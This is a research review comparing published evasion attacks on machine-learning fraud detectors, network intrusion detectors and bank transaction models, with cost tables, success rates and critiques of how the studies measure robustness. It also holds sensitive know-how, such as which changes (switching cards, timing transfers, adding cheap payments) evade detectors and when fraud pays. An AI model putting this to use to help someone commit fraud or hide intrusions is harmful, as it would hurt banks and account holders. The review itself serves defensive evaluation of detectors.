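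An algorithm that edits the finished row could set the payment count to any number and leave the other columns alone. But a fraudster who wants to raise the count from 5 to 12 has to make seven more payments, each with its own amount and its own chance of raising an alarm. Lowering the count is harder, because nobody can remove the owner's earlier payments. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) identifies the detectors' reliance on aggregates such as this count as a reason conventional attacks are difficult to apply to banks. Attacks that plan a whole sequence of payments have to account for the same side effects.

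One payment hardly changes a large merchant's totals, such as the number of sales an electronics chain made in the past month, so Melo and colleagues ignore its effect on them. The fraudster can still get a different total by choosing another shop or another time.

Melo and colleagues, who developed their attacks for use in training detectors, assign costs to the fraudster's actions and then work out how each action changes the aggregates. This avoids charging the fraudster several times for one action. They interviewed fraud experts to help set the costs, which add up to 100 if the fraudster makes every change to the greatest permitted extent:

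| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change network details | 3 |
| Change apparent location | 4 |
| Shift the time by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Use another card with similar details | 33 |
| Use a completely different card | 49 |

The attacks were tested on a detector built from boosted decision trees, using data from a payment network with about 34 million online payments. Although the detector used aggregates, a random search evaded it for roughly 20% to 80% of the attacked frauds, depending on the cost limit. Switching cards was especially effective.

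Two assumptions probably make these attacks look easier than they are. The search had 500 random attempts at each fraud and needed only one to succeed. Switching cards also reset the card's aggregates to a starting value, such as a count of one. This is realistic for a new virtual card, which a fraudster may be able to create with stolen banking details, but a stolen card already in use has its owner's history.

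### How much the prices matter

Kireev and colleagues and Melo and colleagues agree that changing cards costs much more than changing technical details. Kireev and colleagues price a new card at 200 times the cost of a new device type, but Melo and colleagues price a similar card at only 11 times the cost of new network details. Device type and network details differ, but a gap this large suggests that the relative costs are very uncertain. Melo and colleagues describe their values as illustrative.

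Some conclusions would hold even if the cost estimates were far too low. Changing the device and the email would cost only $3 even at ten times Kireev and colleagues' estimate, so disguising a $100 payment would still be worthwhile. The TwitterBot result is more sensitive to such errors because so many of the attacks failed to break even. It also depends on the assumption that a follower is worth a dollar.

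Price changes in criminal markets can also affect whether an attack is profitable, even if the detector stays the same. In the first invented example, suppose a large data theft cuts the price of the $20 change to $5. The attack now costs $6, so disguising the $15 fraud earns $9 instead of losing $6. A bank that had tested its detector at the old prices would have classed that payment as safe from this attack.

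Kireev and colleagues suggest that a defender should estimate the lowest prices an attacker might pay. A detector that withstands attacks at those prices also withstands them at higher ones. This is sensible, but the lower the assumed prices, the closer this test comes to one that ignores cost.

The gain is uncertain too. Counting the full amount of a payment as profit ignores what the fraudster loses when reselling the goods. If stolen goods sell for half their price, a $40 fraud brings in only $20, which doesn't cover the $21 attack. Errors in the gain and in the prices can therefore shift the result in opposite directions.

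Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid setting prices by hand, because *CaFA* uses its limits on the number and size of changes to measure effort. This makes it easier to test detectors in many areas, but every categorical change counts the same, whether it is a new device or a new card. Kireev and colleagues set out to replace this kind of counting.

### Failed attempts and repeated frauds

Kireev and colleagues assume the attacker can query the detector as often as needed, see its score each time and submit only a payment that will pass. They note that the search takes thousands of queries, but don't count them in the cost of the attack. A fraudster without private access to the detector has to attempt a real payment for every query. Lunghi and colleagues assume that a failed attempt may get the card blocked.

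A more realistic calculation includes the chance of success, p, and the cost of losing the card, k. The expected profit is

p · g − c − (1 − p) · k.

For the invented $200 fraud, with a 50% chance of success and a $20 card, the expected profit is $100 − $21 − $10 = $69. A $40 fraud would earn $19 if success were certain, but with a 50% chance of success it has an expected loss of $11.

The cheapest attack on one detector may be unreliable against another. In the 2018 experiment on Twitter accounts, flipping the first classifier's label took an average of 2.2 changes, and these attacks also fooled four other classifiers between 38% and 74% of the time. Attacks that made the first classifier at least 75% confident in the wrong label took 3.9 changes and fooled the others at least 84% of the time. A fraudster who can't see the bank's model may therefore have to spend considerably more than the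 minimum on changes.

Fraudsters can spread the cost of learning over many cards. Lunghi and colleagues developed an attack that learns from each accepted or blocked payment, and tested it on simulated payments where the attacker could not see aggregates for the customer or the shop. Its success rate against a neural network averaged 80% over the first 300 frauds and 97% over the first 4,000, which means about 60 failures in the first 300 attempts and about 60 more in the next 3,700. If each failure cost the fraudster a $20 card, the average loss would be about $4 per attempt over the first 300 and about 30 cents per attempt after that.

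Against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the rate rose only from 24% to 28%. The forest had missed 18% of frauds before any attack, so the fraudster gained little from thousands of attempts. The attack adjusted numbers such as the amount and didn't choose between categories, so it shows how learning can get easier with practice, but not how quickly someone could learn which merchant codes or devices to use.

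Fraudsters can also reuse the changes they make. If the $20 delivery address in the first example works for ten frauds and the $1 device change is new each time, the cost per fraud falls from $21 to $3, and each $15 fraud makes a profit of $12. Kireev and colleagues calculate costs for one record at a time, so their method would count the full $20 for each fraud and reject all ten as unprofitable.

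## Whether domain constraints protect intrusion detectors

Researchers can apply network rules to an evasion test by limiting the attack's search to records that obey them, or by running an ordinary attack and then discarding every record that breaks a rule. An attack that searches within the rules often keeps most of its success, while an attack that ignores them can lose nearly all of it once the tester removes the invalid records. Some of the disagreement about how well network rules protect a detector comes from this difference in method.

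### Attacks that follow rules learned from data

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) built domain constraints into the search for adversarial examples. They treated the protocol as a "primary feature", meaning a field whose value limits what other fields can contain. They let a protocol appear with a service, flag or other column if at least one training record contained both. In NSL-KDD, this allowed 112 columns for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP.

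Their attack adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a record one step at a time. In each round, it uses gradients to find the column whose change would most raise the score for "benign" and lower the scores for the other classes. The original JSMA either raises the value in every column it picks or lowers every one, depending on a setting, whereas the adapted version chooses the better direction for each column.

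After each change, the attack checks the protocol. Suppose it changes the service of a UDP record from tftp_u to ftp, both file-transfer services. In the training data, ftp appears only with TCP, so the attack also switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero any column that TCP records don't use. For the rest of the search, it can change only columns that TCP allows. These extra changes count towards the perturbation budget.

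In one NSL-KDD run, the test set contained 6,416 attack records, and the detector classified 2,532 of them (39%) as benign before any change. Of the other 3,884, the adapted attack disguised at least 99% in each class of intrusion. It changed an average of about four of the 123 columns, which may mean fewer than four fields, since swapping one category changes two columns. Success rates on UNSW-NB15 were also above 95%, about the same as on the two image datasets that Sheatsley and colleagues used for comparison.

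They also looked for a single set of changes that would disguise many records. They counted how often the adapted attack raised or lowered each column, took the most common changes, and applied them all to new records. These "adversarial sketches" disguised up to 100% of the records they were tried on, and sometimes three changes were enough to disguise more than 80%. An intruder with a sketch wouldn't need to run a new search for each record. Sketches also transferred between neural networks trained on separate parts of the network data at an average rate of 97%, compared with 73% for attacks prepared on individual records.

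In a final experiment, Sheatsley and colleagues let the attack change only randomly chosen sets of NSL-KDD's 41 fields. They used the records that the detector had classified most confidently, which made the test harder. The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attack could change only about 12 fields, and it was just under 50% with five.

However, this is an average over random sets of five fields, and some sets might work almost every time while others almost never work. An intruder's set isn't random, and the fields that are easiest to change in real traffic may not be the ones that matter most to the detector.

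### What learned rules can miss

The learned rules link each field to the protocol but not to the other fields, so they can allow impossible records. In NSL-KDD, the flag S0 marks a connection that never opened, and num_access_files counts operations on files that control access to a system. Nobody could have reached a file through a connection that never opened, but the rules allow S0 with a high file count because each can occur in TCP records.

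The constraints also omit relations between numbers. NSL-KDD records the share of recent connections that went to the same service and the share that went to different services. If one rises, the other has to fall, but a rule that only checks whether TCP records use both columns will allow any pair of values.

Learning from examples can also make rules too strict. Rules learned from NSL-KDD, which is based on traffic from the 1990s, would reject some ordinary modern web traffic because HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, runs over UDP. Conversely, one faulty training record is enough to make the rules permit an impossible combination.

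The biggest gap in the domain constraints is that they don't ensure that the intrusion still works. Nearly all the successful NSL-KDD attacks changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised num_access_files. Sheatsley and colleagues found that these changes evaded detection because records with these values are mostly benign in the dataset. The altered records satisfy the constraints because IRC traffic over TCP is possible, but an intruder who is flooding a web server can't switch to IRC and continue the attack.

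Sheatsley and colleagues agree that a flood attack should still be a flood after it is altered. They argue that this is very hard to check for an old dataset, because the test would need a network with similar hardware and software. For reconnaissance, it is also hard to tell whether an intruder collected useful information. Their random-field experiment was meant to avoid this problem by showing that attacks still succeed when many fields can't change, whichever fields are essential. The experiment makes the result more convincing, but it doesn't identify any attack that would work on a real network.

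### Attacks that leave the categories alone

Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised this choice of changeable fields for not preserving the function of the traffic. They kept the protocol, service and flag fixed and allowed changes to 29 of the 122 encoded columns in NSL-KDD. Those three categorical fields account for 84 of the 93 fixed columns.

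Most of the changeable values could only increase, since an intruder can add empty packets but may not be able to remove data. The shares of connections to the same and different services had to add up to 1. In UNSW-NB15, 23 of 196 columns could change, and some of these could also decrease, such as the sender's transmission rate.

They tested three ways of searching for changes. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates the most successful candidates. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one neural network to produce records that another classifies as benign. For comparison, they made random changes to up to 15 columns, repeated this 250 times per record, and kept the best attempt.

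The table gives the share of malicious records that passed as normal, averaged over 11 types of classifier.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Random changes | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 36.8% | 58.3% | 65.9% | 57.1% | 66.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 5.0% | 63.2% | 73.7% | 63.2% | 49.9% |

The UNSW-NB15 results are more convincing because the classifiers detected 95% of the unmodified records, whereas on NSL-KDD they missed more than a third. On both datasets, random changes did almost as well as the best method, so these detectors were fragile enough that an attacker hardly needed a sophisticated search. The random method did need a score from a combination of four of the 11 classifiers to choose the best of its 250 attempts.

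Some odd results do not show in the averages. On UNSW-NB15, particle swarm optimisation raised the share of intrusion records that evaded a gradient-boosting classifier from 0.6% to 98%. On NSL-KDD, the same method cut that share from 32% to 1%, so an intruder who prepared an attack on substitute models could be easier to detect than one who changed nothing.

The study probably also gives the attacker too much freedom. It set no limit on the size of a change, so a random increase could raise a field to any value up to its maximum. Adding a few empty packets to a connection is easy, but adding enough to match the largest transfer in the dataset may be impractical or attract attention.

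### Counting attacks that are both valid and successful

Suppose an ordinary attack produces 100 altered records. The detector misclassifies 92 of them, and 80 of the 100 break a network rule. A reported success rate of 92% would be wrong because it would include invalid records, but we can't calculate how many valid records evaded the detector from these two figures.

| | Misclassified | Classified correctly | Total |
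|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rules | 12 to 20 | 0 to 8 | 20 |
| Breaks a rule | 72 to 80 | 0 to 8 | 80 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Only 20 records obey the rules, so there can be at most 20 valid evasions. Eight records failed to fool the detector. Even if all eight were valid, the other 12 valid records must have succeeded, so the number of valid evasions is between 12 and 20. To find the exact number, the tester has to check whether each record both obeys the rules and fools the detector.

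The range is often wider. If the detector had misclassified 54 records instead of 92, there could be anywhere from 0 to 20 valid evasions. Multiplying the misclassification rate by the share of valid records gives about 11, but that estimate is right only if valid and invalid records are equally likely to be misclassified.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks can be much less likely to succeed when the altered records must obey domain constraints. They ran seven standard attacks on malicious NSL-KDD records and then removed the altered records that broke the constraints. Up to 80.3% were invalid, depending on the attack. They generated the attacks against a simple neural network and tested how well the same altered records fooled other classifiers. The table shows the success rate, which they call severity, before and after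 filtering.

| Classifier | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.8 → 1.7 | 35.8 → 25.6 | 36.3 → 25.6 |
| Random forest | 48.0 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 | 41.6 → 4.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.4 → 0.9 | 35.3 → 25.8 | 35.4 → 44.1 |
| Convolutional network | 54.4 → 0.2 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 23.8 → 10.0 |

PGD changes every column a little, so it easily breaks rules about categories. JSMA changes only a few columns, while the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. Against the first three classifiers, the Carlini–Wagner attack kept most of its success after filtering. The effect of the rules therefore depended heavily on the attack.

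Grini and colleagues describe the fall from 53.8% to 1.7% as a reduction of 52.1%, which understates the effect. The rate fell by 52.1 percentage points, or about 97% of its original value.

The success rate for nearest neighbours rose after filtering, so the later figure must be a share of a smaller set of records, such as those that passed the filter. If both rates were shares of all the altered records, removing some could not have raised the rate. A PGD record may pass the filter because the attack hardly changed it, which would also make it less likely to fool a classifier.

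As published, the filter keeps only TCP records, so it would discard even unaltered UDP or ICMP records. If the experiment included such records, the share of records counted as invalid is too high. But the filter also misses many impossible records, because it checks the protocol, service, flag and other yes-or-no columns but not whether a connection's size, duration and error rates are consistent.

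More importantly, the attacks did not apply the rules during the search. The experiment is good evidence that standard attacks produce many invalid records and that counting these as successes overstates the threat, but it doesn't show how well an attacker who knew the rules would do.

The same problem affects Grini and colleagues' comparison of substitute models. When they prepared attacks on a convolutional network, PGD and three other methods produced no valid records. They suggest that complex models are more robust under network rules. Another possible explanation is that these four methods follow the rules poorly when applied to that model, and that a search designed around the rules would succeed.

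### A search designed around the rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents such a search, called CAA. It first runs CAPGD, the gradient attack for tables that FraudBench also used. If CAPGD fails on a record, CAA tries a slower genetic search. Both stages use a penalty that measures how far a record is from obeying the rules.

For example, one of their credit datasets requires a loan to last 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts to be no higher than the total number of accounts. The penalty is

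min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A 40-month loan for someone with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. The gradient attack maximises the loss minus this penalty, which steers it towards valid records. CAA counts an attack as successful only if the final record satisfies every rule, stays within a distance limit and gets the wrong label.

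The network data came from CTU-13, a collection of normal and botnet traffic. Each record has 756 fields, 432 of which the attack could change, and must satisfy 360 rules. For example, the average packet can't exceed 1,500 bytes, a minimum can't exceed its maximum, and two ways of adding up the packets sent must give the same total. The attack also can't reduce the number of connections.

The table shows the percentage of botnet records that five neural networks still detected. The last column shows the results when only the 34 rules on packet size apply.

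| Network | No attack | All rules, 100 search rounds | All rules, 1,000 rounds | Packet-size rules only, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The rules gave TabNet no protection. They made attacks on VIME and RLN harder to find, but a search ten times as long succeeded against both models. TabTransformer and STG withstood the attacks almost as well with 34 rules as with 360, so most of the rules can't be the main reason for their robustness. STG learns to ignore some fields, and it may be robust because it relies mostly on fields that the attack couldn't change, but Simonetto and colleagues don't test this explanation.

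Testing only with CAPGD, a weaker attack, would have given a very different impression, because it didn't fool any of the five networks on a single botnet record when all the rules applied. But the genetic search reduced TabNet's detection rate to zero, so the rules had mainly blocked CAPGD's way of searching.

On CTU-13, detectors based on decision trees resisted attacks better than the neural networks did. A direct attack reduced detection from 95.6% to 92.2% for a random forest and from 97.3% to 76.3% for XGBoost, a type of boosted trees. Attacks prepared on the neural networks had little effect on the tree-based detectors. But the longer searches were run only on the neural networks, one of which, RLN, had also looked secure after 100 rounds.

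CAA succeeded more consistently on LCLD, a loan dataset with only ten rules linking its fields. Before the attack, the five networks identified between 66% and 70% of the loans that borrowers failed to repay. Under attack, four of them identified less than 8%, while STG identified 54%. The attacks also transferred to tree models, reducing the share identified by a random forest from 64% to 5% and by XGBoost from 68% to 9%.

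The experiments with different groups of CTU-13 rules partly support the idea that more rules give more protection, at least for short searches. The comparison between CTU-13 and LCLD is weak evidence for it, because the datasets also differ in subject, number of fields and how well the models worked before the attack.

### The meaning of "categorical" in a recent study

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), "categorical" refers to types of intrusion, not to categorical features. The paper compares how well detectors withstand attacks on different classes, such as port scans, and on broader categories, such as reconnaissance.

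The experimenters applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD to a table of 30 features. A random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27% under the smallest change tested. A convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy. The experimenters used the convolutional network to generate the attacks on the forest, because a forest has no gradient.

Changes to the protocol probably did not contribute to the random forest's collapse in performance. Raj and colleagues encode TCP, UDP and ICMP as integers. If the codes are 0, 1 and 2, their standard deviation can't be more than 1. The largest change in the experiment was 0.1 standard deviations, which would move the code by at most 0.1. If a decision tree splits halfway between two codes, the record would stay on the same side of the split.

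The features also include a timestamp and an identifier for each connection, which the study converts to an integer too. A forest can reach very high accuracy by learning which identifiers or times occurred during an intrusion. If the adversarial attack could change these columns, even a small shift might make what the forest had learned useless. This would be a serious flaw in the detector, but it would provide little evidence about whether an intruder could disguise real traffic.

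### Which fields produce the success

Attacks can have a high success rate without changing categories. Alhajjar and colleagues kept all three categorical fields fixed, but the average share of UNSW-NB15 intrusions that passed as normal rose from 5% to 74%. The CTU-13 fields describe packets, bytes and durations for each port, so CAA also succeeded there by changing numeric values. Preventing an intruder from changing the protocol, service and flag is therefore not enough to protect a detector that relies on other fields the intruder can influence.

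It is harder to tell how much changing the categorical fields helps an attack. Sheatsley and colleagues changed the service in nearly every successful NSL-KDD attack, but they usually changed a numeric field as well, and they don't report the success rate with only the categorical fields frozen. Their experiment with random sets of five fields could have provided a comparison, since about a third of all possible sets contain the protocol, service or flag, but they report only the overall average.

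The two NSL-KDD studies both attacked a similar type of neural network, so we can roughly compare their results. Alhajjar and colleagues kept the categories fixed and raised the share of intrusions that went undetected from 27% to 86%. Sheatsley and colleagues allowed the categories to change and raised it from 39% to almost 100%. Some of the difference may come from the categories, but Sheatsley and colleagues also had white-box access to their target, while Alhajjar and colleagues prepared their attack without using the target at all.

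UNSW-NB15 includes the sender's transmission rate, which is the amount of data sent divided by the duration. An intruder who sends 1,000 bytes in one second has a rate of 8,000 bits per second. To double the rate, the intruder has to send the same data in half a second or twice as much in the same time. The rules that Alhajjar and colleagues describe cover linear relations, such as two shares that add up to 1, but not ratios like this one. Their attack could therefore double the rate and leave the size and duration unchanged, which is impossible in a real connection.

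A test that changed real packets and recomputed all the fields would avoid this kind of error. The success rates above for NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CTU-13 all come from edited tables, so they are good evidence that simple network rules don't make a detector robust, but they don't measure how often an intruder would succeed.

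## How well attacks work against payment models the attacker cannot see

Most of the attacks on intrusion detectors used the target itself or a model trained on very similar data. A fraudster seldom has either, because banks keep their models and training records private, and a declined payment reveals little more than the decision. A fraudster can still prepare an attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the bank's model, or make real payments and learn from the ones that go through, so secrecy protects a bank only if both methods work badly.

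### Attacks on payment histories

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked neural networks that read a client's payments in order, each with a merchant code, an amount and a time. One network predicted whether a client would default on a loan, another predicted whether the client would leave the bank, and two others predicted which of four age groups the client belonged to. None of these tasks is fraud detection, and few people would gain from being placed in the wrong age group. The experiment is still useful because merchant codes carry much of the information and because the researchers varied how much the attacker knew.

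Each target was trained on 65% of the data, and the attacker was given a substitute model trained on the other 35%. The attacker never queried the target. This counts as a black-box attack, but the attacker is unusually well informed because it has labelled payment histories from the same source in the same format.

Some attacks replace payments anywhere in the history, while others only add payments at the end. An ordinary client can add payments by making purchases but can't edit the bank's record of past ones. The attacks also differ in how they choose new merchant codes. The gradient method moves a code's embedding in the direction that raises the substitute model's loss, then picks the real code with the nearest embedding. Sampling Fool hides some payments and fills the gaps with plausible codes from a language model trained on payment histories. It generates at least 100 versions and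 keeps the one that most worsens the substitute's prediction.

### What the reported accuracy measures

Fursov and colleagues report "adversarial accuracy", which their text defines as the share of clients that the target classifies correctly after the attack. Their formula instead gives the share of clients whose predicted label stays the same, whether or not it was correct. The value for one attack on the first age dataset is 0.49, which means that the attack lowered accuracy from 56% to 49% under the text's definition, or changed 51% of the predictions under the formula.

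The reported adversarial accuracies were probably calculated with the formula. On the second age dataset, an LSTM with an accuracy of 67% has an adversarial accuracy of 0.82 after one attack. It would be very strange for an attack to raise the model's accuracy from 67% to 82%, but not for it to change only 18% of the predictions.

A changed prediction counts as a successful attack only if the original prediction was correct. Suppose an attack changes 53% of the predictions of a model that classified 56% of clients correctly. If it changed every wrong prediction, it changed correct predictions for only 9% of clients, so it succeeded on about 16% of the clients the model had classified correctly. If it changed only correct predictions, the success rate is about 94%. The published averages are not enough to narrow this range.

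### Results with and without the model

The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed. The first number in each cell is for an attacker with full access to the target, a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM). The second is for an attack prepared on a substitute GRU. The third is for an attack prepared on a convolutional network and used against an LSTM.

| Attack | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Leaving the bank | Loan default |
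|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, replaces payments | 100 → 51 → 52 | 99 → 79 → 22 | 91 → 53 → 70 | 98 → 33 → 24 |
| Gradient, adds payments | 100 → 53 → 70 | 95 → 81 → 20 | 65 → 54 → 57 | 86 → 56 → 36 |
| Sampling Fool, replaces payments | 93 → 55 → 55 | 78 → 71 → 22 | 50 → 31 → 54 | 21 → 22 → 16 |
| Sampling Fool, adds payments | 77 → 51 → 60 | 85 → 75 → 18 | 47 → 38 → 50 | 20 → 27 → 35 |

The attacks that add payments inserted 2 or 4, or 6 on the loan data. The replacement attacks changed about 2 to 15 payments on average.

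Gradient attacks lost the most effectiveness when the attacker had no access to the target model. On the loan data, the share of predictions they changed through replacements fell from 98% to 33%, even though the substitute model had the same architecture and was trained on data from the same pool of clients. Sampling Fool's success rate fell less on most datasets, but it was also lower to begin with.

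Attacks on the second age dataset were clearly weaker when the substitute had a different architecture from the target, with the gradient attack that adds payments falling from 81% to 20%. Fursov and colleagues conclude that such a mismatch makes attacks markedly weaker, but the other datasets show no consistent pattern. Of the 16 comparisons in the table, seven fell, eight rose and one stayed the same. The target also changed from a GRU to an LSTM, so the mismatch is not the only possible cause of the differences. In a further test, attacks prepared on a GRU changed 98% of a convolutional network's predictions on the first age dataset, so a bank can't rely on an unusual architecture for protection.

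Many of the changed predictions were probably near the decision threshold before the attack. In the attack that changed 51% of predictions on the first age dataset, the target's confidence in its original answer fell by an average of only four percentage points. Fursov and colleagues don't report how many predictions would change if the attacker added random payments, so the substitute model may have contributed little to some of these results.

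They write that changing no more than two payments on average fools a model with probability of at least 0.8. Their black-box results mostly contradict this. Of 23 results with a GRU substitute and a GRU target, only three reach 0.8, all on the second age dataset. Only one of the three used as few as two payments. It was a version of Sampling Fool that adds payments one at a time, and it changed 88% of the predictions.

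### Added payments are cheap but easy to detect

The merchant code matters much more than the amount in these attacks. On the first age dataset, Fursov and colleagues added a single payment and capped its amount. The attack changed 91% of predictions with a cap of 300 and 96% with a cap of 100,000, with no steady trend in between. This test probably gave the attacker full access to the model, because four added payments changed only 53% of predictions when the attacker had a substitute model. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker could use small purchases.

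Fursov and colleagues also trained a second network to distinguish attacked histories from real ones, and tested it on equal numbers of each, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The network detected added payments with at least 96.7% accuracy on every dataset. For Sampling Fool replacements, its accuracy was between 42% and 66%. It also failed to detect gradient replacements on the first age dataset, where the attack changed fewer than two payments per client, but it was 80% to 95% accurate on the other datasets.

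Gradient attacks that add payments are probably easy to detect because they keep using the same few merchant codes. On the first age dataset, they used only 8% of the available codes, and 11% of the added codes had already appeared in the client's history. Sampling Fool is harder to detect when it replaces past payments, but a client can't replace payments already made. Someone could plan months ahead and choose suitable shops throughout, but this attack would be much slower.

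Even an accuracy of 96.7% may not be enough in practice. If the errors fall equally on real and attacked histories, the network wrongly flags 3.3% of honest clients. A bank with 100,000 clients would have about 3,300 false alarms, even if there were very few attackers. The paper also doesn't report testing the detector on any type of attack missing from its training data.

The other defence, adversarial training, added about 15,000 attacked histories with correct labels to the training data. On the second age dataset, this made a GRU resistant to most of the attacks, but Sampling Fool still worked. Here too, the most durable attack was one that alters past transactions.

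Adding payments may also change the correct answer, and Fursov and colleagues' measure does not check for this. If a loan applicant starts making large payments to betting shops, for example, a higher predicted risk of default could be correct. *πCreds* (2026) describes an attack that accounts for this. The attack adds a fixed number of copies of the cheapest available payment to a history. It then picks a random position among the added payments, tries several random replacements that fit within a spending limit, and keeps any that increase the model's loss. After repeating this many times, it works out the correct answers for the extended history and counts a success only if the model's answer is not among them.

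The models that Fursov and colleagues attacked score a client's whole history, but many fraud detectors score each payment as it arrives. This makes the attack harder, because every payment a fraudster adds to help a later one pass would have to get past the detector too.

### A competition between attackers and defenders

Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) organised a competition, described in *Designing an attack-defense game*, in which participants attacked one another's models. Alexey Zaytsev also worked on the study by Fursov and colleagues, so the competition and that study are not fully independent, but participants designed most of the competition's methods.

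The task was to predict loan defaults from histories of 300 payments, each with a merchant code, amount, currency and time. An attack could change up to ten of a client's payments, or about 3%, and each amount had to stay within the usual range for its merchant code. In the first phase, attackers had full access to a GRU trained on 50,000 clients. In the second, the ten best attackers competed against the ten best defenders and had to prepare their changes without seeing or querying the defenders' models.

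The organisers measured the models by ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random client who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model with a lower AUC tends to rank clients who repaid as riskier than defaulters. With full access to the model, the best attack reduced the GRU's AUC to about 0.25, compared with about 0.69 under the organisers' simple baseline attack. Against models the attacker could not see, the average fall in AUC was only about 0.05.

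The winning attack was a random search. For each of the ten permitted changes, it generated 10,000 candidates, scored them on the attacker's own models and kept the best 100. It randomly chose whether to score with the GRU or with a collection of 100 boosted-tree models. Each boosted-tree model was weaker than the organisers' baseline model, but their variety was meant to help the attack transfer to models of an unknown type.

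The organisers also tested a set of attacks and models in more detail. The table shows the ROC AUC of four models, with the attacker limited to ten changes per client.

| Model under attack | No attack | Random changes | Attack prepared on the GRU | Attack prepared on the boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| GRU averaged over random parts of the history | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
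| Boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Several boosted-tree models with a filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

An attack was very effective when prepared on a model similar to the target, but did little more damage than random changes when prepared on a different kind of model. The attack prepared on the GRU lowered the boosted trees' score by 0.023, compared with 0.015 for random changes alone.

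The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, where the task was to predict which clients would leave the bank. Three changes reduced a GRU's score from 0.77 to 0.37 when the attacker prepared them using that GRU, but only to 0.72 when the attacker prepared them using boosted trees.

The last model in the first table belonged to the winning defenders. Its filter is a separate classifier that removes each payment that seems to come from an attack. Zaytsev and colleagues trained it on examples from some of the attacks, so it may do less well against a new attack.

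Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence, but their results support this only for attackers who guess wrongly about the model. The attack on the single boosted-tree model also reduced the score of a pair of boosted-tree models from 0.74 to 0.43, although this was an easy case of transfer because the pair included the attacked model. An attacker who knew only that a bank used boosted trees would probably be less successful than that, but more successful than one who prepared the attack entirely on a neural network.

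These scores don't measure how often dishonest borrowers would succeed. An attack can lower the ROC AUC by making defaulters look safe or by making reliable clients look risky, and the competition rewarded both. A borrower would only want to look safer. Participants also replaced past payments, which an applicant can't do.

The two studies seem to disagree about how well attacks transfer, but they measured different things. Fursov and colleagues counted every changed label, including those of clients near the decision boundary. A small shift in scores can change many of these labels while barely changing the ranking of clients, and so the ROC AUC. The competitors also built varied models, including boosted trees with their own sets of aggregates, while Fursov and colleagues compared neural networks that read the same raw sequences.

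### Bank transfers when the attacker controls only two fields

Both studies so far concern credit and customer behaviour. For fraud, the most detailed test of how an attacker's knowledge affects the attack is by Carminati and colleagues, who used two datasets of real online transfers from one bank and added artificial frauds. Some of the same researchers had already attacked Banksealer, a fraud detection system in use at a bank. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018), they found that an attacker who knew how Banksealer worked could hide frauds by imitating the customer's habits.

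In the later study, the attacker has infected the victim's device, can see a month of past transfers, and can make new ones. The money has to reach an accomplice's account, so the attacker can't freely choose the recipient or the country and fully controls only the amount and the time. The study therefore provides little evidence about changing categories, but it does distinguish between several kinds of attacker knowledge.

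The attacker trains a random forest as a substitute for the bank's detector and chooses an amount. The attacker then tries times just after each of the victim's past transfers, and just after those transfers drop out of the bank's aggregates for the last hour, day, week or month. For each candidate, the attacker recomputes the aggregates and tests the transfer on the substitute, then submits only those it accepts to the bank. The attacker makes no test queries, so every transfer they submit to the real detector is an actual fraud.

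The table shows the percentage of submitted frauds that passed when the attacker aimed to make five transfers of €15,000 from each victim. The last column shows how often the bank detected an attack on a victim when the attacker had only old data.

| Detector | Old data from the same bank | The detector's training data | Old data and the list of features | Full knowledge | Attacks detected (old data) |
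|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62 | 59 | 65 | 100 | 68 |
| Neural network | 88 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 22 |
| XGBoost | 87 | 83 | 93 | 100 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Active learning | 84 | 78 | 90 | 100 | 36 |
| Banksealer | 75 | 75 | not tested | 100 | 26 |

Partial knowledge of the detector made little difference. An attacker with the detector's own training data did no better than one with data from two years earlier, and learning which features the detector used raised the share of attacks that passed by at most six percentage points. The choice of detector mattered more, since a random forest would have detected 68% of attacks and logistic regression only 5%.

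The 100% in the full-knowledge column is guaranteed, because this attacker has an exact copy of the detector and submits only transfers that the copy accepts. The share of planned frauds that the attacker could go ahead with is more informative. It was 32% for the random forest and 97% for logistic regression.

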